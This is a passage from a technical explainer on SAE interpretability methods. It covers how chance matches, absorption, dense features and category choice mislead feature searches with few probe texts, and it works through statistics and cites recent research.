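Simpler scores often work as well as complex ones. Karvonen and colleagues selected features by difference of means because earlier work had found it about as accurate as more complex methods. Ma and colleagues ranked features by Cohen's d, repeated their analysis with AUC and the firing-frequency ratio, and got consistent results. But both groups used large collections of texts. With five texts on each side, one odd text can change a feature's rank considerably, so it makes sense to compute two or three scores and look at the activations where the scores disagree.

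### How many features pass by chance

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper points out that interpretability methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Searching a dictionary for features carries a similar risk because it tests thousands of features at once.

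The earlier estimate of chance matches assumed only 1,000 features. In a dictionary of 16,384, each active on a random half of all texts, about 512 would be active on all five category texts, and about 16 of those would also be inactive on all five contrast texts. They would look like perfect candidates. In general, if each of N features is active on a share p of all texts, the expected number that pass the filter by chance is

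N × pⁿ¹ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁰

The table gives this number for a few values of p and sizes of the two sets:

| Category and contrast texts | p = 50% | p = 30% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 256 | 152 | 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 16 | 7 | 0.1 |
| 5 and 20 | 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.02 | 0.003 | less than 0.001 |

Features in real dictionaries vary widely in how often they are active, and pooling by maximum raises all of these frequencies. Features that are active on a large share of all texts are the most likely to pass by chance. If a feature is normally active on one text in a hundred and passes with five texts on each side, the result is almost certainly not due to chance, although the cause may be a confound rather than the category. This is another reason to measure how often each candidate is active in a natural corpus. The expected numbers hold even if features tend to be active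 together, but the actual number then varies more, and a group of related features may pass at once.

Adding category texts can make the strict filter reject a good feature. A feature that represents the category well but is active on only 80% of the category's texts has a 33% chance of passing with five category texts and an 11% chance with ten. Adding contrast texts is less likely to exclude such a feature, if it is rarely active outside the category. For larger sets, allowing a few exceptions or using AUC works better.

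The graded scores are just as vulnerable to chance. There are 252 ways to divide ten texts into two groups of five, so if a feature's activations are all different and unrelated to the category, the chance that the five category texts have the five highest values is 1 in 252. With 16,384 such features, about 65 will have a perfect AUC. As a rough estimate, if the activations were normally distributed noise, about 2,000 features would have a Cohen's d above 0.8, conventionally a large effect, and about one would exceed 4.4. The values of 4.0 and 4.6 for features B and C in the example are therefore much weaker evidence than they look.

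Statistics has standard corrections for running many tests, but they need more data. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) compares the activations of 24,576 features between cases where GPT-2 succeeds at a task and cases where it fails, and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which suits a search where someone reads every significant feature by hand. To reach the usual 5% level with 16,384 features, the best feature must have a p-value below 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. With five texts on each side, a test based only on the order of the activations cannot give a p-value below 1/252, or about 0.004. No feature could pass that test with fewer than 11 texts on each side. A t-test can give smaller p-values with fewer texts, but it assumes roughly normal activations, and most SAE activations are zero.

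Other methods accept some false positives but limit their share. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses one called knockoffs, which gives each feature an artificial copy. The copies are correlated with one another and with the other features in the same way as the originals, but add no information about the category. Enkhbayar trained a sparse probe on both and counted a feature as a discovery if the probe gave it clearly more weight than its copy. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, this selected 129 of 512 features on 4,096 film-review sentences sorted into positive and negative.

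The method needs more texts than features, so Enkhbayar reduced a dictionary of 32,768 features to the 512 with the highest average activation, which may have removed rare but relevant ones. The 10% limit also depends on how well a normal distribution describes the activations. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations is too strong, since the probe may not use a relevant feature if another one provides the same information.

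### Shuffled names and held-out texts

A simpler way to estimate how many candidates arise by chance is to shuffle the category names. The researcher reassigns the names to the texts at random, keeping the group sizes the same, and repeats the entire search, including every filter and ranking. Suppose the real names give 40 candidates and the shuffled ones give 12 on average. Then about 12 of the 40 are probably due to chance, though shuffling doesn't identify which ones. Unlike the formula above, shuffling uses the features' actual frequencies and correlations.

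One can also record the highest score in each shuffle. If a feature's real score is above nearly all of these maxima, chance is unlikely to explain it, even after searching the whole dictionary. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used this test on answers by the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, comparing 1,633 answers full of philosophical vocabulary with 1,994 answers to practical prompts, such as requests for recipes. The largest difference of means averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles, compared with 31.55 for the real grouping. They used raw differences because all the differences in a shuffled comparison are small, and dividing them by their variation would make the largest one look misleadingly extreme.

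With a handful of texts, the same test can easily fail to single out any feature. By the estimate above, dozens of features would have a perfect AUC in a typical shuffle of five texts against five, so no feature could score higher with the texts in their real categories. In that case the researcher needs more texts.

Shuffling should respect the design of the texts. For matched pairs, the researcher swaps the category names within each pair, so that the two versions of a text stay in opposite categories. Five pairs allow only 32 arrangements. In a crossed design like the one for anger and questions, the researcher should shuffle the names separately within the statements and within the questions.

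A shuffle test cannot detect confounds. If every angry text ends in an exclamation mark, a feature for exclamation marks will do far better with the real category labels than with shuffled ones, and so pass the test. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which uses shuffled labels in a different kind of experiment, describes the control as a check on whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect.

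Features reach the top of a list partly through luck, so their scores on the texts used to select them are too high on average. Scoring them on held-out texts, which play no part in the selection, solves this problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* selects features on one part of its data and evaluates them on another. It takes the 150 features with the highest scores, and it does not present their all exceeding its threshold as a finding, because that results from choosing the highest scores.

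Almost certainly none of the 16 chance candidates in the earlier example would pass again on five new category texts and five new contrast texts. Using all 20 texts from the start would have removed just as many, but held-out texts also give a fair estimate of how often a candidate is active inside and outside the category. They are even more useful if they come from another writer or source, because they may then lack the confounds of the original set.

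### What SAE-based classifiers show about few examples

If SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe on a few well-chosen features should be able to learn a category from few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a sentence is grammatical. They took the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text, selected the features with the largest absolute difference of means (16 or 128 in most tests), and trained a sparse linear probe on them. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks, directly on the model's activations.

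They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the five baselines improved results. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. With plenty of training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. With between 2 and 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes didn't improve the average at any size. SAE probes also had no advantage when classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

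Very small training sets also made it hard to choose a method, since most methods had perfect validation scores. Kantamneni and colleagues broke these ties in favour of SAE probes, so they often chose SAE probes for these sets. A researcher faces the same difficulty when dozens of candidate features score perfectly on a few texts.

On 60 of the datasets, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baseline 2.2% of the time. Pooling, by taking the maximum over all tokens, raised this to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learned which tokens to weight, and let both methods choose between pooling and the last token, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a new design did better than earlier SAEs on the SAEBench tasks but only marginally better on the 113 datasets.

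Tyagi and Heimersheim obtained more encouraging results for small sets, though mostly for probes in general. They trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes with 1,024 features, on 1 to 10 positive examples. The positives were spam emails in one task and dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B in the other. Using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty), rather than only as many as there were positives, raised the AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost vanished. The gain was also unreliable on spam text messages, as opposed to emails. AUC rose slightly, but the probes caught fewer spam messages at a strict false-alarm rate.

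Doubling the set with machine-written positives also helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. But with ten or twenty times as many positives, most probes got worse, apparently because they adapted to the style of the generated texts.

Extra contrast texts are usually easy to find, and the table of chance matches suggests that they should also help a feature search. But the accuracy of these probes is not evidence that any one of their features represents spam or dishonesty, because a probe can combine many features that are each only loosely related to the category. In the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, accuracy generally rose with the number of features, as you would expect if few categories had a single good feature of their own.

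A feature that classifies texts well on its own may be responding to something other than the intended category. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's texts from human ones with an AUC of 0.82. It was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often. Another feature had an AUC of about 0.99 for each of three news topics, but apparently responded to the length of the text. These scores came from held-out texts, but those texts had the same confounds because they came from the same datasets.

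A feature can also match the topic and score well but respond to only some of the texts about it. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The French phrase didn't activate the feature at all.

A mediocre score, however, may result from mislabeled texts. A feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences had an AUC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. Many of its apparent errors were sentences like "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with CoLA on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than either a probe with 128 features or the baseline,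 both of which were trained on CoLA's labels.

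## Why one text activates many features, and how the list grows

A probe text written for a single category can activate thousands of features. Most are incidental, meaning they are active for some reason other than the text's category. Scoring removes many of these but not all, and the rest are easier to recognise if you know where they come from.

### Every token adds features

The Llama SAE described earlier has an average of 121 active features per token, so a text of 50 tokens has about 6,050 activations above zero. Many of these belong to the same feature at different tokens. If all 65,536 features were equally common and activated independently at each token, the text would activate about 5,800 different ones. The real number is lower because some features are far more common than others, and a feature that is active at one token is often active at others too. But even a fifth of 5,800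 would be more than a thousand features for two or three sentences.

Comparing two similar texts removes the features that respond to both in the same way, but many remain. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares prompts with corrupted versions of the same prompts in Gemma 2 2B, using one SAE for each of the model's 26 layers, with an L0 close to 100. Between 10,700 and 31,100 features had different activations in the two versions, or roughly 400 to 1,200 per layer. These counts include tiny differences, so setting a minimum size would shorten the list. The counts are also large because a changed word affects the model's activations at every later token, so it helps to put the difference between two matched texts as near the end as possible.

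### What a single token activates

Templeton and colleagues give a good example of how much one word can activate. They listed the five most active features on "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge":

1. the Golden Gate Bridge itself
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, again in several languages
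5. names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

All five features fit the text. A researcher with a category called "landmarks" would want the fifth, and one interested in translation might want the second, but the word activates all five regardless of the category.

A text's topic, language, grammar and format can also activate features, as can the position of each token. Templeton and colleagues found features for particular positions in a list, regardless of what the list contains, and others for elements of Python syntax. They also gave the model a sentence in which John says that he wants to be alone, and had it predict how John feels. Leaving aside features that respond to the start of the text, the most active feature represented a need to be alone. The next two were active on the "be" in "want to be" and on the word "alone". A feature for sadness had one of the two largest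 effects on the prediction, but it was not among the three most active.

Many features respond largely to particular words. Ma and colleagues measured how much of each feature's total activation came from the 30 tokens that activated it most strongly on average. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30% to 78% of the features they examined got more than half of their activation from their 30 tokens.

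Grammar involves many features too. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, trained sparse linear probes to recognise each of 17 parts of speech from the SAE features of Llama 3 8B. They counted how many of each probe's top features were needed so that 95% of the tokens in that part of speech activated at least one. They found no one-to-one match, since each part of speech had a group of features. The groups varied a lot in size, and related parts of speech shared some features. Almost every text contains nouns and verbs, so features from these groups will turn up in any search, and they cancel out only if the two sets of texts have similar grammar.

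A researcher who reads only the most active features can miss important ones, as the Kobe Bryant prompt shows. The five features that most affected the answer included those for the Lakers, California, and a Los Angeles area code, which ranked 70th, 97th, and 162nd by activation, even though the prompt has only 12 words. Templeton and colleagues call this a somewhat cherry-picked example, so important features may often rank higher than these did.

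### Splitting, absorption and features that work in groups

One concept often takes up several features, which researchers call feature splitting. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has eleven features for San Francisco. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one feature covers tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another covers those that start with a capital "L". They detect splits by adding features to a probe one at a time. If a probe for a concept does much better with two features than with one, the second is probably part of the same concept.

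Splitting lengthens the list, but the parts are usually easy to recognise. Absorption is worse because it leaves gaps in features that otherwise look reliable. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and it also encoded the fact that the word starts with S.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, and both are present on the word "short". An SAE with a separate feature for each direction has to activate both at a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. If the "short" feature points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the vector alone. The sum has length √2, so the feature's value is √2 and the penalty is about 1.4λ, with an equally accurate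 reconstruction. Training therefore pushes the SAE towards a feature for S that is inactive on "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a small SAE trained on artificial vectors made from four directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one could occur only together with another, the feature for the more general direction stopped activating whenever the specific one was present. In the real model, the "short" feature pointed only a fifth as strongly towards "starts with S" as the main feature did, but its activation was about five times as large. Switching it off greatly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect disappeared once the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

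Researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Researchers measure these rates against linear probes, not the model's own units, so a high rate means that the features don't follow human categories neatly, but it doesn't prove that the SAE misdescribes the model.

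A general feature may therefore fail a strict filter because of one word in one text, while several narrow features appear in its place. For example, a feature for lying might be inactive on a text about a forged signature because a feature for forgery has absorbed it. The researcher would then find the feature for forgery, which looks incidental, and no feature for lying.

Some features also make sense only together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B that were active at the same token more often than expected by chance. One group in Gemma responds to the word "of" in expressions of quantity. One feature in the group is active in all such expressions, and others respond to "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature in "many of", but weaker in "almost all of". The relative strengths of the features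 carry the meaning, which a list of only the active features would leave out.

Clarke and colleagues found fewer and smaller groups of this kind in larger SAEs. But larger SAEs also have more splitting and absorption, so changing the dictionary size doesn't get rid of the problem.

### Features that are active almost everywhere

A few features are active on a large share of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. With max pooling, such features count as active for almost any text. If a feature has a 10% chance of being active on each token, independently of the other tokens, it has a 99.5% chance of being active at least once in a text of 50 tokens.

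Dense features seem to reflect information that the model keeps available most of the time, rather than an accident of training. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features had no comparable effect.

Some features track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Others depend on the part of speech, the first letter of the words the model is likely to produce next, or how uncertain the model is about the next token. A strict filter will usually remove such features, but a difference of means may keep them. For example, if the angry texts have short sentences and the calm texts have long ones, features that track sentence position will differ between the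 two sets.

Other dense features are harder to spot because their meaning seems to change from text to text. They come in pairs with opposite directions, and each pair appears to track the current main idea. In one text, a pair in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference.

Sun and colleagues strengthened one feature of such a pair at a time and had a language model judge which feature's example passages the resulting continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge was undecided in 4% of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 71% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features might still have a general meaning that is hard to put into words. But if the meaning changes with the text, such a feature could separate angry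 from calm texts in one small set and do something quite different in the next.

### Massive activations

Another group of features arises because some values in the residual stream are far larger at a few tokens, often the first in the text, than anywhere else. Delisle and Tan show how these values distort SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the activations lay along a single direction.

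A single feature could represent that direction, but so could several features that add up to it while their other components cancel out. Training a top-k SAE doesn't favor the single feature, because top-k limits how many features are active, not how large their values are. Each training run therefore produces a different combination, of 38 to 106 features depending on the model. At the affected tokens in three of the models, about 63 of the 64 active features pointed at least partly along this one direction, leaving almost none to represent anything else.

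These features also look important, because switching one off disrupts the cancellation and makes the model's predictions much worse. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect had no counterpart in an SAE from another training run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 features chosen at random.

In a search with contrasting texts, most of these features should cancel, since nearly every text activates them. They are a bigger problem for anyone who ranks features by their activation on one text or by their effect on the model. Leaving out the first token is enough for Llama 3.1 8B, where it reduces the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but not for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the share remains at 99.7%. For existing SAEs, Delisle and Tan recommend dropping every feature that points noticeably along the dominant direction. This removed less than 4% of the features, and 77.5–96%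 of the 50 most important remaining features then recurred in other runs.

Not every SAE needs this treatment. The two Gemma 2 models in the study didn't have the problem, and neither did SAEs trained with a penalty on activation size, like the one in the formula at the beginning.

### How the list grows with more texts

A set of probe texts yields a feature vocabulary, the whole list of features that were active on at least one of them, with their labels. If feature i is active on a share pᵢ of texts, the chance that n texts all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected size of the vocabulary is therefore

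V(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 common features, each active on half of all texts, and 10,000 rare ones, each active on 1% of texts:

| Texts | Common features seen | Rare features seen | Vocabulary | Seen in one text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 600 | 600 |
| 10 | 999 | 956 | 1,955 | 923 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 3,310 | 4,310 | 2,703 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 6,340 | 7,340 | 3,697 |

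After ten texts, the list includes practically every common feature, so all further growth comes from rare features, which have the least evidence behind them. After 40 texts, more than 60% of the vocabulary has been active in only one text.

A feature that only one text activates can appear in only one category. If the 40 texts belong to four categories of ten, each category will have about 675 of these features, even if none of them is related to the category. Naming them after the category would then give them all misleading labels.

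The number of features that appear in only one text also gives a good estimate of how many new features the next text will add. In the example, each of the 40 texts activates, on average, 2,703/40 ≈ 68 features that no other text does. A 41st text will add about as many (67 by the formula). The researcher can make this estimate without knowing how common the features are. As long as the estimate is high, the list is far from complete.

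The number of different words in a text grows in much the same way. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) presents Heaps' law, under which a text of N words contains roughly C × N^η different words, with η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, four times as much text contains twice as many different words. In the example above, going from 10 to 40 texts makes the vocabulary 2.2 times as large. Under mild assumptions, Heaps' law follows from Zipf's law, which describes how a few words are very common and most are rare.

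SAE features can have a similar distribution. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 features on models built for document search, with 16 features active at each token. The number of documents in which a feature occurred roughly followed Zipf's law, so they could use the features like words in BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare words more weight. Giving rare features more weight makes sense in a large collection, where a rare feature singles out a few relevant documents. But in a set of 40 probe texts, a feature that appears once may be there by chance.

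Real dictionaries can contain features far rarer than those in the example. In the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had about 12 million live features, a concept that occurred once in 12 million words of training data still had about an even chance of having its own feature. The list of activated features eventually stops growing, because a dictionary is finite. The 252,284-token collection that Bondielli and colleagues used activated 130,246 of their SAE's 131,072 features, nearly the whole dictionary.

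Rare features also tend to be less reproducible. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs from different training runs and finds that features that don't recur are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that do. Some of the unstable features respond to punctuation or word fragments.

An easy remedy is to keep only features active in at least two texts, which would cut the vocabulary in the example from 4,310 to about 1,600. Raising the threshold for counting a feature as active also helps. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) uses SAE features to find the topics of documents, and counts an activation only if it exceeds 80% of the feature's nonzero activations in the SAE's training data. It then uses a language model to remove features that look irrelevant to any topic, such as those for low-level grammar.

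Such rules can also throw away good features. If a category includes several kinds of text and only one text is about forgery, a feature for forgery may well appear only once.

### The case for welcoming the surplus

All these extra features are a nuisance only if the researcher has already decided what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody has. They observe that in the tasks where SAEs did badly, people specified the concept beforehand, for example by asking whether a text mentions dogs. Kantamneni and colleagues got their disappointing results on tasks of this kind. In another such test, on 500 concepts, logistic regression on the model's activations and asking a language model each detected the concepts better than an SAE did. This is not surprising,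 since an SAE's copy of the activations can't contain more information than the activations themselves. But unlike an SAE, those other methods don't provide a ready list of concepts that might be present.

One of their examples comes from Anthropic's work with a method closely related to the SAE. A language model had written the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features were active for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that would end the couplet. The model had apparently planned its rhyme in advance. Hardly anyone would have thought of "rabbit" as a category for the first line.

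Peng and colleagues also reply to the complaint that features are unreliable. If absorption stops a feature from activating on some texts where it should, a detector built on that feature will fail, but someone looking for ideas can still take the concept from the feature and check it directly on the texts.

Much of their evidence comes from their own method, HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) present in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The method starts with a large set of texts and an outcome for each, such as how many clicks a headline received. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and an SAE with about a thousand features learns to reconstruct these vectors. A sparse linear model then predicts the outcome from the features, with its penalty set so that it uses exactly 20 of them.

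The features get labels only at this point. For each feature, the researchers give a language model ten texts on which the feature is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and the model describes what distinguishes them. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that best predicts the feature's activity on 200 other texts. The label therefore describes the texts that activate the feature, not the outcome that led to the feature's selection.

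Movva and colleagues tested the method on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines that mention surprise get more clicks or that those with a question for the reader get fewer. A language model marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis. After correction for multiple tests, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. Raters judged 24 of the 30 significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches to be helpful. Running the method on the speeches cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes.

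Much of this success seems to come from the SAE itself. When Movva and colleagues left it out and selected features from the embeddings or a small neural network instead, at most 30 of the 60 hypotheses were significant. The labels also fitted less well, with an average F1 score of at most 0.64, compared with 0.84 with the SAE. The F1 score combines how many of the right texts a label catches with how few wrong ones it includes.

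They also prove that a good label for a predictive feature must itself be predictive. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without some property, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ

where δ is at least 1 minus the label's precision or recall, whichever is lower. This supports the order of the steps, but it guarantees little in practice. An F1 score of 0.84 means that δ is at least 0.16, and S was between 0.09 and 0.26 for the significant headline hypotheses. The test on held-out texts is much stronger evidence than the proof.

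Jiang and colleagues also searched without deciding beforehand what to look for, using an ordinary SAE with features at every token. They compared answers by the chatbot Grok-4 with those of nine other models and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often. The difference was 20 percentage points, as measured by a language model that checked the answers one by one. In another test, they hid ten texts with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They recovered the hidden combinations by looking for pairs of features that often occurred together although their labels had little in common. So a feature that appears in few texts can reflect a real pattern. A language model given the same texts found the combinations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

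It's hard to get results like these from a handful of probe texts. HypotheSAEs selected its features on 8,800 pairs of headlines, 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews, and its SAE encodes one vector per text instead of one per token, which keeps the number of surplus features small. The outcomes also existed before the search, since readers had already clicked on the headlines and the speakers already belonged to a party. In a set of probe texts, the outcome is a category the researcher wrote into the texts, and any quirk of the writing may predict it just as well.

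## How the categories bias the labels

The quickest way to label a candidate feature is to name it after the category whose texts activate it. If the texts about anger activate a feature and the other texts don't, the feature is labeled "anger". This saves a lot of reading, but the label then depends on things that have little to do with the feature, such as which categories the researcher thought of, how broad they are and how their texts are written. So a label can be wrong even if every score is correct and no feature passed by chance.

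### Only the categories on offer can become labels

A search with angry, joyful and neutral texts has three possible labels, and none of them is right for a feature that detects exclamation marks. The search names the feature after whichever category scores highest, and in the results this label looks the same as a correct one.

More categories reduce the problem, but only if the researcher thinks of the right ones. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues argue that methods based on concept labels or contrasting prompts favour simple concepts that people know how to annotate, such as tense, pronouns or language. They imagine a model that reads a short biography and estimates whether the person has a six-figure salary. For doctors and painters, the estimate depends only on occupation, but for jobs in between, such as accountants, it also depends on gender. A researcher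 who compared only doctors with painters would miss the effect of gender.

### A shared trait can pass for the category

Suppose a feature responds to questions, whatever their tone. A researcher writes ten angry texts, ten joyful ones and ten neutral ones. People often express anger through questions like "What's wrong with you?", and eight of the angry texts are questions, as are one joyful text and one neutral one. The feature is active only on these ten questions, so the researcher names it "anger".

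The scores give no reason to doubt the label. The feature is active on eight of the ten angry texts and two of the 20 others. If ten of the 30 texts were picked at random, the chance of getting at least eight angry ones would be about 1 in 3,400. In a large dictionary, a few features would score this well by chance, but this one would score well again on new texts by the same writer, who would presumably keep expressing anger through questions.

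Now the researcher writes ten calm questions, such as "What time does the library close?", and the feature is active on all of them. The label depends on where these texts go:

| Use of the ten calm questions | Anger | Joy | Neutral | New category | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 80% | 10% | 10% | none | anger |
| Added to the neutral texts | 80% | 10% | 55% | none | anger |
| Replace the neutral texts | 80% | 10% | 100% | none | neutral |
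| New category called "calm" | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% | calm |
| New category called "question" | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% | question |

The feature is the same in every row, and the last two rows use the same texts. Only the last label is right, and the researcher would get it only after suspecting that the feature responds to questions. Comparing the angry texts with each other would have raised that suspicion without adding any, since the feature is active on all eight angry questions and on neither of the two angry statements.

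Real searches have the same problem. In *a peek inside the black box part 1*, GPT-2 features that stood out for one category of text turned out to detect syntax rather than meaning.

### Another contrast set gives another label

The features named after a category depend on the texts it is compared with, even when the category's own texts stay the same. For example, comparing a set of French recipes with English news reports yields features for both French and cooking. Comparing the same set with English recipes yields only the features for French, because the cooking features cancel, and comparing it with French news reports yields only the features for cooking. "French recipe" is the wrong label for all of these features, and the contrast set determines which of them get it.

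A category name alone therefore leaves out the comparison that produced it. For example, if the search finds a feature that is more active on French recipes than on English ones, the label "French recipe feature" omits the comparison with English recipes.

### Broad and narrow categories

The label also ends up as broad as the category. Someone who compares animals with vehicles will take a pet feature for an animal feature, and someone who compares dogs with vehicles will take it for a dog feature. The second comparison even gives a perfect score, because every text about dogs activates the feature and no text about vehicles does.

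Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a pet neuron to show how scores for labels can go wrong. It sees six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active on the dogs and the cat. The overlap in the table is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either:

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
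|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The pictures that activate the neuron all fit both "pet" and "animal", so someone who looks only at those pictures can't tell which label is right. If they instead check only whether pictures of a given kind activate the neuron, they can't tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat", because pictures of all three activate it. A search with fixed categories is close to the second case, since it starts from texts of a given kind and checks whether they activate the feature.

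Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores have these weaknesses by damaging the concept labels for neurons whose correct concept they knew. In one test they deleted half of the correct labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. In another they added as many wrong labels as there were correct ones, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases for nearly every neuron. Only five of the 18 scores passed, including correlation, F1 and the overlap in the table.

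Two scores common in feature searches failed the first test. When half of the correct labels were missing, the difference of means fell for only 60% of the neurons. AUC, in the form defined earlier (called "inverse AUC" in the paper), fell for only 53%. The main reason is that most concepts are rare. If anger occurs in 1% of texts, wrongly counting half of the angry texts as "not angry" hardly changes the average of the "not angry" group. So a feature for anger in general can get an almost perfect AUC for the category "anger at neighbours", even though that label is too narrow.

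### Incidental features inherit a name

Naming features after categories also labels features that respond to incidental details. Suppose a deception text about a forged cheque is the only text that mentions a bank. A feature for banks will be active on that text alone, so it will be labelled a deception feature. If the only bank had appeared in a story about a kind cashier, the same feature would have been labelled a kindness feature.

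In the earlier example with 40 texts in four categories, each category had about 675 features that were active on just one text. Someone counting them might wrongly conclude that the model devotes hundreds of features to deception. Longer or more varied texts would also raise a category's count, so one concept could seem more richly represented than another when only the writing differs.

### Rare categories and the base-rate error

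Even a feature that has a real connection with its category can get a misleading label if the category is rare. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of deceptive texts and 2% of all others. In a set with equal numbers of both, 98% of the texts that activate it are deceptive:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.02) ≈ 0.98

This percentage is the feature's precision. But deception is much rarer in ordinary text. If it makes up 0.1%, a million texts contain 1,000 deceptive ones, of which 900 activate the feature. The other 999,000 texts activate it 19,980 times. The precision is then

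900 / (900 + 19,980) ≈ 0.04

| Share of deceptive texts | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

The feature still carries information about deception, because a text that activates it is about 43 times as likely to be deceptive as an average text. But about 22 in every 23 texts that activate it are about something else, so someone who read a random sample of them would be unlikely to label the feature "deception". The share of deceptive texts might be larger among the strongest activations, if deception activates the feature more strongly than other things do.

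Some scores don't reflect this problem. If we count only whether the feature is active, its AUC is 0.94 in both the balanced set and ordinary text, because AUC doesn't depend on how common the category is. F1, which depends on precision, falls from 0.94 in the balanced set to 0.08 in ordinary text.

A small contrast set can't rule the problem out. For at least half of the activating texts to be deceptive, at most about 0.09% of the other texts could activate the feature. To establish this with 95% confidence, a researcher would need about 3,300 contrast texts with no activations. If none of 20 contrast texts activates the feature, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. These figures assume that the contrast texts resemble ordinary text. A rate measured on gardening tips may be far lower than the rate on novels or court reports.

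### Two image datasets, two sets of labels

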